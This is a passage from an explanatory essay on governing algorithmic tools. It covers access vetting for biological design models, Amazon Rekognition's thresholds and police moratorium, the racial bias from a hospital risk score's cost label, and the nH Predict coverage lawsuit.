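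It is also hard to tell whether a person is dangerous. Feldman and colleagues accept that their scheme can't fully stop a state that sets up a front institution, or a scientist who misuses a genuine position. They expect it mainly to deter individuals acting alone and to make misuse traceable. Traceability helps investigators after an attack and may discourage someone who fears prison, but it offers less protection against an attacker who doesn't expect to survive or be caught.

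Even though output screening is weak, developers don't have to rely on trust in users alone. They can also keep the dangerous ability out of the model, as Evo 2's developers tried to do, which doesn't require them to recognise a bad output or know the user. Vetting therefore suits abilities that developers are unwilling to remove because some scientists need them.

### Researchers without an institution

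Any scheme based on affiliation favours people who already have one. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed worried about scientists at new or poorly funded organisations, particularly in the Global South, because common signs of legitimacy tend to reflect wealth and reputation. At its lower levels, NTI's framework accommodates these scientists by accepting membership of a relevant group or a reasonable explanation instead of a university email address. One interviewee thought it important for a person, rather than automated checks, to assess what applicants submit.

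Feldman and colleagues are stricter. They see little reason for unaffiliated people who aren't doing advanced biological research to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic agents. This is hard to dispute for the most dangerous tools, since the same people couldn't work unsupervised with a live pathogen either. Independent researchers can still find an institution to sponsor them and answer for what they do.

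Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk, but an institution may refuse for many other reasons. It would have to check a stranger's project, supervise the work and risk its own standing with the host, in return for very little. A capable researcher in a country with few trusted institutions could be refused several times without anyone finding a fault in the work.

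Feldman and colleagues want hosts to share lists of users and institutions that have lost access, so that nobody can simply move to another tool. One host's mistake could then exclude someone from most of the field. They would also let hosts cut off a whole institution that repeatedly vouches for problem users, and innocent colleagues would lose access too. Yet they leave review deadlines and appeals to whoever runs each system. The guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals that Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues propose for data would be at least as useful for these tools.

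### What vouching institutions stand to gain

Institutions also have their own interests. A university benefits from its scientists' grants, discoveries and publications, and a company laboratory exists to develop products, so each would be deciding whether to approve work it wants to succeed. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues describe a similar problem in American research oversight. The NIH, the world's largest funder of basic research, has often directed that oversight, and it delegated much of the work to committees inside the institutions. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that complete self-regulation is probably inappropriate for pathogen data, and want an arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their patrons.

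Feldman and colleagues rely on consequences to correct the bias, since an institution that vouches carelessly may lose its reputation and its access. They cite the American programme for dangerous pathogens and toxins, in which institutions control daily access but the government decides which materials to regulate and checks individuals through the Department of Justice. Their own scheme could start without a government role, under each host's terms of service. This makes it quicker to introduce but leaves out the independent oversight that the government provides in the American programme.

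The threat of losing access also works unevenly, because a university has a strong reason to approve its own leading scientist, whose success it shares, and very little reason to take a risk for an outsider. Such conflicts of interest could make the system too lenient with insiders and too strict with everyone else. Feldman and colleagues admit that competition may also make a company hosting a tool hesitate to cut off users, which is one of their reasons for a shared list. Government checks for the riskiest tools, which they suggest as a later step, would reduce both problems but might create another. One of NTI's interviewees said that some scientists may fear identifying themselves in case their research makes them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

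### Disagreement about which abilities to allow

Before anyone can vet users, someone must decide which abilities need vetting, and biologists don't agree on this. Rosetta Commons (2025), a community of researchers who develop protein-design software, told the US government that it expected no consensus on which risk measures work best. The options it listed included limits on training data, refusals, restricted access and more institutional oversight.

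Developers of viral models have reached different conclusions from the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3. Protein Set Transformer was trained on viruses, and its developers judged the risk to be low, partly because only 0.2% of the training viruses infect people and 1% infect mammals. Four of the training viruses are on an American list of bioterrorism agents. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale* keeps sequences from human pathogens in its data. It argues that its models are much less risky than Evo because they analyse sequences and aren't built to generate complete new ones.

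Both arguments have some force, but one depends on how much dangerous material the model was trained on and the other on what it can produce. NTI's misuse scenarios include tools that only predict the properties of pathogens, so a model that writes no sequences could still fall into the higher levels. Under the data proposal, new sequences of the kind both teams used would require at least managed access if the viruses infect eukaryotes. Each team chose the standard it used to assess its own model, and no organization yet exists that could tell either team its choice was wrong.

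### Tools that are already public

None of the access schemes can control copies that people have already downloaded. Feldman and colleagues say that their system fails for open models and that developers must therefore not release these tools openly. Evo 2 and the open version of ESM3 have already been released, so the exclusions from their training data remain the main safeguard inside the models. Feldman and colleagues suggest that governments could use research funding or export controls to keep the most capable future models on supervised computers.

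Controls on new tools could still be worthwhile. Yassif expects large datasets to produce more powerful models over the next few years, and thinks AI agents will make those models much easier for non-experts to use. If so, the tools already public would gradually become a smaller part of the danger. But the value of the controls depends on other developers and countries adopting similar rules, as Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues concede about their own proposal.

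Checks by DNA manufacturers apply to designs from any tool, public or restricted. A design can't infect anyone until someone makes the DNA, and many people order DNA from specialist manufacturers. American guidance from 2024 calls on these companies to verify customers and compare orders with sequences of concern. Feldman and colleagues support such checks but don't think they are enough, because people can share designs or have them made abroad. Manufacturers also have difficulty recognising a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing known. Unlike the developer of an open model, though, they can ask who the customer is before they send anything.

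## Police face recognition and the vendor's usage policy

Companies that sell software over the internet can ask who their customers are, but they may learn little about how those customers use it. Amazon knew that a sheriff's office in Oregon was using Rekognition, its face-matching service. It relied on a usage policy, a set of rules and advice for customers, to influence how police used the results. Reporters then found that the sheriff's office didn't follow the advice. In 2020 Amazon stopped police from using the service to match faces in criminal investigations.

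### From two photographs to a score

To compare two photographs, Rekognition finds the face in each one, crops it and turns it upright, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division. It then converts each face into a face vector, a list of numbers that describes the face, and compares the two vectors. Many face matchers do this by measuring the angle between the vectors. Rekognition returns a similarity score from 0 to 100 and does nothing further. A face vector contains nothing about what people want or believe, so the system has no human model, even though it analyzes people's faces.

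The customer decides what counts as a match, usually by setting a threshold and accepting any pair of photographs that scores above it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false matches, in which the software treats two different people as the same person, but more misses, in which it fails to connect two photographs of the same person. AWS suggests a threshold of about 80 for sorting holiday pictures and 95 for checking identities.

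Choosing the threshold T means deciding how bad each type of error is. Suppose that in 1,000 searches a threshold of 80 gives 50 false matches and 5 misses, while a threshold of 99 gives 1 false match and 40 misses. The table multiplies these invented numbers by three sets of weights for how bad each type of error is.

| Use | Cost of a false match | Cost of a miss | Total cost at 80 | Total cost at 99 |
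|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo album | 1 | 2 | 60 | 81 |
| Arrest on the match alone | 10 | 1 | 505 | 50 |
| Lead in a murder case, checked thoroughly | 1 | 20 | 150 | 801 |

A threshold of 99 is better if police arrest people on the match alone, and 80 is better if they check every lead properly. The software receives the same photographs in both cases, so it can't distinguish between the two kinds of department.

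Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. AWS reports a test by iBeta, an accredited laboratory, on clear, well-lit photographs at a threshold of 95. In the demographic group with the most false matches, about 1.2 in every million comparisons between different people passed the threshold. At that rate, a search of 25,000 faces would produce 0.03 false matches on average, a search of 850,000 about one, and a search of 10 million about 12. These figures are only a rough guide because, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) points out in *FRTE Demographics*, some search algorithms do more than repeat a one-to-one comparison. Blurred security footage would probably give worse results.

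### The ACLU's test and Amazon's reply

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) built a database of 25,000 public arrest photos and used Amazon's Rekognition software to search it for every member of Congress. The test cost $12.33. Snow (2018), in *Amazon’s Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*, reported that the software wrongly matched 28 members to people who had been arrested. The ACLU had left the confidence threshold for a match at Amazon's default of 80 percent.

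The software compared each of the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 photos, making more than 13 million comparisons. Only about two in a million gave a false match, but about 5% of members were falsely matched. Nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. That implies that roughly 10% of them were falsely matched, compared with 4% of other members, though these rates are imprecise because there were only 28 false matches.

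Snow, an ACLU lawyer, described two kinds of harm. One was a false match that leads officers to question or search an innocent person, or to approach them expecting a weapon. The other was surveillance that discourages people from protesting or practising their religion, a harm that accurate software could make worse.

Amazon replied only to the first. In *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition*, Wood (2018), who worked on machine learning at AWS, wrote that a confidence threshold of 80% was suitable for many general uses, but that police should use at least 99% and treat a match as only one piece of evidence. Wood compared the ACLU's conclusion to throwing away an oven because someone had set the wrong temperature. According to GeekWire, Amazon repeated the ACLU's test at 99% with a database of 850,000 faces and found no misidentifications.

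The rerun is good evidence that a higher threshold prevents many false matches, but it counted only misidentifications, so it doesn't show how many real suspects police would miss at a threshold of 99. Amazon had also chosen the default threshold. The ACLU complained that within 48 hours the company had gone from a default of 80 to recommending 95 and then 99. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), adds that Amazon had earlier published an example of police use with the threshold at 85.

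### A sheriff's office without a threshold

In early 2019 the Washington County Sheriff's Office in Oregon was the only police customer that Amazon had acknowledged. The office's spokesperson said "We do not set nor do we utilize a confidence threshold", according to Gizmodo's *Defense of Amazon’s Face Recognition Tool Undermined*. The software returned the five most similar faces for every search, however low they scored. Business Insider, citing The Washington Post, reported that deputies didn't see the scores. More than 150 officers made over 1,000 searches in one year, according to Biometric Update's *Oregon police using Amazon facial biometrics with suspect sketches and dead bodies*, and police credited the system with dozens of arrests.

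The office had a reasonable defence. It treated the results as leads, and its policy barred investigators from taking enforcement action on a lead alone. One of its slides showed a correct identification with a score of 96.03, which a threshold of 99 would have hidden. The office considered a missed match worse than a false one because a person would examine every candidate.

Amazon accepted this reasoning. POGO records that an AWS manager and an AWS spokesman both defended the office on Twitter, and that the spokesman spoke positively of police who were "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads". AWS told Gizmodo that it had worked with the office on the proper use of confidence levels. It had also promised to suspend customers who used its services irresponsibly, but a spokesperson said that ignoring the 99% recommendation was not irresponsible use. So police could disregard,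 without penalty, the 99% confidence level that Amazon had cited against the ACLU. In later guidelines, Amazon again told police to use 99% whenever they identify people.

Amazon would not say whether it tracked its customers' thresholds. It probably could have, at least in part, because Rekognition runs on Amazon's computers and customers can send a threshold with each search. Amazon could therefore have rejected police searches with a threshold below 99. But it could not have seen whether a detective checked an alibi afterwards, and the third row of the table depends entirely on checks like that.

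### Accuracy for different groups

Researchers had meanwhile begun to measure which groups the errors affect most. In January 2019 a team at the MIT Media Lab reported that Rekognition was worse at classifying the gender of women and darker-skinned people, and worst for darker-skinned women. Amazon again objected that the researchers might have used the wrong threshold. The stronger objection is that classifying someone's gender is a different task from recognising them. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a NIST study (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), makes this point and tests recognition directly.

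Researchers ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while the rates of missed matches usually differed by a factor of less than 3. In American police photographs, false matches were most common among American Indians and also elevated among Black and Asian people. Women had more false matches than men. But several algorithms developed in China had low false match rates for East Asian faces, and for some highly accurate search algorithms the researchers could detect no difference between groups.

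Most systems apply one match threshold to everyone. If an algorithm gives one group ten times as many false matches at that threshold, whoever set it has accepted ten times the risk for that group, perhaps without knowing it. Separate thresholds could even out the false matches, but the software would first have to sort suspects by race or sex. AWS advises customers to apply the same policies to all groups, because inconsistent thresholds could be unfair. That advice is sensible as a rule against prejudice, but it doesn't guarantee that every group faces the same risk of a false match.

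Public audits seem to push vendors to improve what the auditors measured. In *Saving Face*, Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) tested three companies' software on photographs of 80 celebrities. For gender classification, which earlier audits had covered, Amazon's accuracy differed by only 0.5 percentage points between the best and worst groups. The gap was 19.1 points at Clarifai, which nobody had publicly audited. But for age estimation, Amazon's gap was 29.1 points. Raji and colleagues infer that companies may fix only the tasks where public audits have found fault. They also warn that pursuing equal accuracy can make a harmful use look acceptable, which was the ACLU's worry about surveillance.

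### The moratorium and the terms in 2026

On 10 June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of its face recognition. It exempted groups that look for missing children and trafficking victims, and said it hoped Congress would use the year to pass rules. IBM had left the business days earlier, and civil rights groups and some of Amazon's investors had been pressing Amazon to stop selling to police (Fortune, 2020). In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium until further notice (Reuters, *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software*, 2021).

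The moratorium was still in the service terms that AWS updated on 11 May 2026. It covers the use of face comparison "by police departments in connection with criminal investigations", except to identify or find missing persons. A neighbouring clause sets conditions for any "Law Enforcement Agency" that uses face comparison in criminal investigations:

- A trained person must examine the evidence independently before anyone acts on an identification in a way that could affect civil liberties.
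- The agency must train its staff and publicly disclose how it uses face recognition.
- Sustained surveillance of one person requires an independent review, such as a warrant, except in emergencies that threaten death or serious harm.

Neither clause includes a threshold of 99 or any other number. The two clauses are also hard to reconcile, since one sets conditions for investigations and the other forbids police departments to use the feature in them. "Police departments" is probably the narrower term, which would allow some federal agencies or prosecutors to use the feature, but the moratorium clause doesn't define it. After a Department of Justice disclosure about the FBI and Rekognition, an Amazon spokesperson told Computer Weekly that the service has many features unrelated to faces and that nothing in the disclosure indicated a breach.

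Outsiders have little means of checking whether police comply with the policy. A former employee alleges in a lawsuit that British police have run Amazon's face recognition on millions of custody photographs. AWS denies breaching the moratorium, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it reported the claim. AWS can ask customers for information to verify that they comply with its terms, but it promises to search a customer's face vectors only on the customer's instructions, or where the service or the law requires it. That promise protects the people in the database but may make misuse harder for Amazon to notice.

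A ban on police accounts is still much easier to enforce than a rule about thresholds or human review, because Amazon needs to know only who the customer is and roughly what the searches are for. It doesn't have to monitor how individual detectives use the system.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

Amazon's moratorium does not apply to police who buy from other vendors. In January 2020, five months before the moratorium began, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The Michigan State Police had run a blurred image from the shop's security video through a face-matching system that didn't use Rekognition, and it had returned Williams's old driving licence photo. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security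 contractor, who picked Williams but had seen only the video.

The line-up added little to the evidence from the face recognition search. The software had searched a large database for someone who resembled the thief in the video, so a witness comparing faces with the same video was likely to choose the man it found, whether or not he was guilty. In 2023 Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and also innocent, after a similar search and line-up.

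Williams sued with the ACLU's help. In June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put that person in a line-up. Officers must be trained in the technology's use, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and the department must audit its cases since 2017 in which it used the technology to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

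Here the person who suffered the harm helped to define it. The rules apply to the step that caused the harm, whichever company's software the police use and whatever the match score. A court can also demand the case files, which no vendor could easily do.

Elsewhere, many departments have had similar rules and ignored them. *Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation published in January 2025, examined records from 23 police departments that had kept enough detail to show how they used face recognition. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people the software picked out, with no independent evidence connecting those people to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests nationwide, and found that police could have ruled out most of those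 people with basic work such as checking alibis. The sample isn't representative, because many departments keep poor records or wouldn't release them, but departments with no records are unlikely to have been more careful.

### How well people check a match

When police search without a threshold, protection against a false match depends on the person who reviews the candidates. Grother and colleagues call this use "investigation". The software returns a fixed number of faces, perhaps 50, even if the right person isn't in the database, so every such search produces false candidates. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are poor at rejecting these, and that their ability varies from person to person.

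In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested people on lists of candidates that an algorithm had selected from passport photographs. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, but highly trained specialists beat both groups by 20 percentage points. The task is difficult because the algorithm selects the people who look most alike.

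Another problem is that a computer's answer can influence the person comparing the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 343 volunteers to rate how likely it was that two photographs showed the same person. Some volunteers judged without help. Others saw a label, "same" or "different", which the researchers said was an earlier decision by either a computer or a person. The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale, and a computer's label had as much influence as a person's.

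The volunteers could still tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as before. The computer's label changed how much similarity they required before calling a pair a match, and a "same" label lowered that threshold. Keeping judgment with people raises the question of whether their values influence the system, but in this experiment the system's output influenced the volunteers' judgments.

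The people rating faces in this study were volunteers. A detective can look for other evidence, but one under pressure to make an arrest may also be more willing to accept a match. Hiding the score, as Washington County did, might reduce the computer's influence, but it also hides how weak the best of five candidates may be. Amazon told the Post that it expected police to "pay close attention to the confidence" of matches made from sketches, which the county's deputies could not do. It might be better for a trained examiner to compare the faces without seeing the computer's ranking, and for a different officer to look for evidence unrelated to the face.

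### Who should set the limits

The ACLU wanted Amazon to stop selling face recognition to government. Its best argument is that Amazon couldn't supervise what happened after a search. The Washington County case supports this, since Amazon didn't enforce even the advice it could probably have checked. But a vendor can reverse its refusal to sell. Amazon imposed the moratorium without a vote and could lift it the same way, and a department that loses Rekognition can buy from a competitor. Some of the searches a department gives up might have solved serious crimes, although the exception for missing persons preserves one of the least controversial uses.

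Amazon could build the threshold into the software, starting with a default of 99 for police accounts, so that it applies even to customers who never read the guidance. This would take little work and would have prevented most or all of the ACLU's 28 false matches. It would do much less for someone like Williams, because a lookalike who scores above the threshold in a database of millions may be even harder for a witness to reject. Nor can a threshold make detectives check the matches that pass it. It would also have removed Washington County's correct match at 96.03.

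Wood suggested that government could specify the confidence level for police, and AWS said that governments are free to develop policies on acceptable use. POGO wants a law that requires human review, limits the weight of a match as evidence, and makes independent testing a condition of police use. Several American states and cities had restricted or banned the technology by early 2020, and the EU has since limited some police uses of biometric identification. Raji and colleagues caution against laws that treat a good audit result as proof of safety, since an audit covers only the tasks and groups that its designers chose.

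Elected bodies have the strongest claim to make the central decision of how many innocent people police may investigate to find one more suspect. In the Rekognition dispute, vendors and sheriffs each made that decision without asking the people in the database. A legislature can also bind every vendor and department at once. But the Post's findings suggest that a legal requirement for human review would achieve little unless someone outside the department checks the files. A court can enforce Detroit's rules, which specify what evidence an officer needs before an arrest. Until legislators adopt something similar, a vendor that can't supervise police use has good reason to refuse to allow it.

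## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Police rules often tell officers to check a face match before acting on it, and a careful officer can discover a false one. American hospitals similarly ask doctors to check some of the scores that software gives their patients. One widely used score accurately predicted how much patients would cost, as its makers had trained it to do. But hospitals used it to decide who was most ill, and so passed over many of the patients who most needed help.

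Care management programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This help is expensive, so hospitals rely on software such as this risk score to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, American health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied this score, one of the most widely used.

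### How the hospital used the score

Outsiders rarely see how commercial software reaches its results, but Obermeyer and colleagues worked with a large academic hospital and had the scores, the data behind them, the quantity the software predicted and the patients' later medical records. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured patients from 2013 to 2015.

The software predicted each patient's total medical spending for the following year from a year of insurance claims. It used the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and costs, but not race. The quantity a model learns to predict is called its label, and choosing the label is part of the specification.

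The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for enrolment. For patients above the 55th percentile, it sent information to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help them. Scores below the 55th percentile did not lead to a referral.

The hospital's actual goal was to find the patients who would benefit most from extra help. Benefit is hard to predict because it requires estimating how each patient would do with and without that help. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most, and the makers of the score used future cost to represent need. Kumar and Garrabrant described this kind of conversion from a vague task to a well-specified one.

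Predicting cost was a reasonable choice. Sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurers already record costs, and the programme was partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries also judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms of this type by how well they predicted cost.

### Right about cost and wrong about illness

Obermeyer and colleagues tested whether the score was calibrated, meaning that Black and White patients with the same score had the same average outcome:

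E[Y | R, White] = E[Y | R, Black]

Here R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The result depends on the choice of Y. The score did well when Y was the next year's cost, because Black and White patients with similar scores had similar costs. At the median score, care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059.

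Judged as a predictor of illness, the score did badly. At the score's 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier research, the difference in diabetes severity alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

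The score could be right about cost and wrong about illness because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, it spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list several likely reasons, including poor transport, work and child care duties that leave no time for appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in *The long road to fairer algorithms* that treatment people can't get is by definition cheaper.

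Simple checks would have missed the problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes Black patients as typically having lower costs, but in this sample their care cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540) because they were sicker. Their costs were lower only in comparisons between equally ill patients. Black patients also made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those selected automatically, so an auditor who compared only those two numbers might have thought the score favoured them.

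Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how many Black patients the score had passed over. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until patients of both races at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The higher figure is an ideal, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a working score has to predict.

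Leaving out race did not prevent any of this. The choice of label also brought in information about behaviour, because medical spending depends on whether patients seek care and on what doctors and insurers agree to provide. Software that predicts spending has to predict those decisions, so the score contained a model of human behaviour, though its makers may have thought of it as a model of disease.

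### Two patients and one place

Suppose a programme has one place left and two patients could fill it. Patient A has four chronic conditions, lives near the hospital and sees specialists regularly. Patient B has five chronic conditions but can't easily take time off work, so B misses appointments and ends up in the emergency department. The predictions in the table are invented, and in this example they all turn out to be correct.

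| Label | Patient A | Patient B | Who gets the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost next year | $10,000 | $6,000 | A |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | $1,000 | $4,000 | B |
| Active chronic conditions | 4 | 5 | B |

The software's predictions are correct in every row. Patient A is the right choice if the hospital wants to know who will receive the most care, but patient B is the right choice if it wants to help the sicker patient or prevent an emergency. More accurate predictions wouldn't help B under the first label, because B will cost less.

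A hospital could also combine cost and illness in an index. Dividing each prediction by the larger of the two patients' values gives A 1.0 for cost and 0.8 for illness, and B 0.6 for cost and 1.0 for illness. If w is the weight on cost, the scores are:

A = w × 1.0 + (1 − w) × 0.8

B = w × 0.6 + (1 − w) × 1.0

The two are equal when w is one third. If cost has a greater weight, A gets the place. Medical data can't determine the weight, which depends on how much the programme is meant to save money and how much it is meant to treat illness.

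The hospital originally wanted to know who would benefit most, and none of these labels measures that. B may be too busy to take the nurse's calls, or a few calls might be enough to keep B out of hospital.

### What the doctors' review changed

Doctors could correct the score, since they knew their patients and had their records. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with the patients whom other rules would have chosen.

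Of those who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had filled the same places by drawing patients at random within each band of scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health within each band, the figure would have been 26.9%. By that comparison, the review closed about a tenth of the gap between random selection and selection by predicted health. Ignoring the original score and enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health overall would have raised the Black share to 29.2%.

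The enrolled patients were also no sicker than a random draw from the same bands. They had 3.3% of all active chronic conditions in the sample, compared with 3.4% for the random draw and 6.4% for the patients with the worst predicted health in each band. The doctors' review therefore didn't repair the score, although these figures don't measure the doctors' judgment alone. Enrolment also depended on which practice a patient attended, whether the patient lived in a nursing home and whether their insurance was continuous, and doctors may have had good reasons that the data didn't record.

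There are several likely explanations. A doctor considers one patient at a time, but the error becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of patients by race and illness. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that clinicians may not have known that a Black patient's low score could reflect years of too little treatment. The score may also have influenced the doctors' judgment, as a computer's label influenced volunteers who compared faces.

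The thresholds also meant that doctors could mainly add patients from the middle of the list. The hospital did not ask doctors about patients below the 55th percentile, which excluded sick patients whose low spending put them there. It automatically identified patients at the top of the list, including White patients who were healthier than some of the Black patients it had passed over.

### Predicting illness instead

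Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data. They used the same method for all three, again left out race, and changed only the label. The table covers the patients each model ranked in the top 3%. It shows their share of the costs and illness in the test data, and how many of them were Black.

| Label | Total costs | Emergency and hospital costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients |
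|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Emergency and hospital costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, although the three models were about equally accurate by ordinary measures. The patients selected by illness would account for less of a hospital's total spending, but for almost as much of its spending on emergency visits and hospital stays (18.2% against 18.7%). Obermeyer and colleagues regard this spending as the avoidable part. They add that care management programmes work mainly by preventing crises, and that they increase spending on primary care and help at home. The main advantage of selecting patients by cost is therefore that it captures more of the spending that the programme is less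 likely to reduce.

After finishing their study, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the rest of the software's design and hoped to put an improved label into a later version.

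The 84% is strong evidence that the label caused most of the problem, but it doesn't show that the new label was the right one. The index still gave some weight to cost, and neither patients nor the public had a say in how much. Diagnoses can have the same bias as spending, because a doctor has to see a patient before recording a condition. If Black patients have less access to doctors, a count of their recorded conditions will leave some out, and a score based on that count may underestimate their needs.

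### Who recognised the harm

The makers of the score seem not to have intended to disadvantage anyone, and Obermeyer and colleagues describe the bias as inadvertent. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spent less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, but the makers had not treated unequal access to care as a possible side effect of predicting cost. Independent researchers did so after the software was widely used, and they could do it only because a hospital gave them the data.

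A side-effect penalty would not have helped, because the software's data did not record the care that patients needed but did not receive. Somebody had to suspect that this information was missing, choose a measure of illness and decide to compare patients by race.

Later researchers have tried to make such checks routine. Developers who follow the bias checklist ask whether the quantity they predict is a suitable stand-in for patients' needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method called AEquity and reports that it could identify the least biased of the three labels using only 1,024 patients, about 3% of the available data. A small hospital could probably run such a check. Someone still has to propose the labels and choose which groups to compare, and the method wouldn't reveal harm to a group that nobody had thought of.

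In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped manufacturers would run basic audits before a product reached patients. Kusner and Loftus want developers to work with the people an algorithm affects, and propose a rotating panel of those people to investigate its consequences. A panel that included someone like patient B might have asked early on how people who couldn't get to appointments would be scored.

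### The American rule on decision tools

American law now gives hospitals some responsibility for finding these problems. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. A rule issued under that law (Federal Register, 2024) has a section on "patient care decision support tools". According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, covered organisations must take steps to identify and reduce discrimination when they use AI and other tools in care.

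The rule's section on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi ruled that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had exceeded its authority by treating discrimination based on gender identity as sex discrimination, and it struck down other parts of the rule to that extent. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions, which don't include the section on decision tools, and HHS says that the rest of the rule remains in force. The ruling probably affects decision tools indirectly. A hospital must still make sure that its software doesn't discriminate by sex, but HHS can no longer use this rule's definition of sex discrimination to protect transgender patients. Legislators, officials and judges have therefore all helped decide whose unequal treatment counts as a harm.

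The rule makes a hospital responsible for software even if the hospital didn't choose its label or doesn't know what the label is. This could still work, since the study shows that one hospital's records can be enough to reveal the bias. But a hospital that checked only whether a tool used race as an input would miss the bias in the cost score. A ban on discrimination also doesn't specify which label to use instead. Someone still has to decide whether extra care should go to the sickest patients, the patients most likely to have an emergency or those who would benefit most.

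### The dispute over nH Predict

In the hospital study, researchers could measure how much difference the doctors' review made. A lawsuit over another prediction tool, nH Predict, concerns whether staff really reviewed its predictions. Its developer, naviHealth, belongs to the insurer UnitedHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in the advocacy newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered.

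The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. The newsletter says that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until his death. The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to override doctors and stop paying too early.

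UnitedHealth denies this. A naviHealth spokesman told CBS News that the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need and doesn't decide coverage, and that the lawsuit has no merit (*UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage*). No court has yet decided who is right.

The best-known allegation is that the tool has a 90% error rate. The families base this on the share of denials reversed on appeal, and they also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody would have tested the other 9,980, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, which would make 90% too high for denials as a whole. The high reversal rate does suggest that the first review missed errors in the cases patients challenged.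 If so few patients appeal, appeals would leave any errors in the other denials uncorrected.

The newsletter also reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If this is accurate and the target applied to each stay, reviewers would have had almost no freedom, since 1% of a predicted 20-day stay is less than five hours. If it applied to an average over many patients, staff could have extended one stay only by shortening others. Either way, the target would have tied reviewers' decisions to the prediction, although the purpose of review is to let people decide how to use it.

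The court dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the families argue that UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The company's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Because the company put human review in writing, patients can enforce it in court, and the families can win by showing that UnitedHealth didn't provide it.

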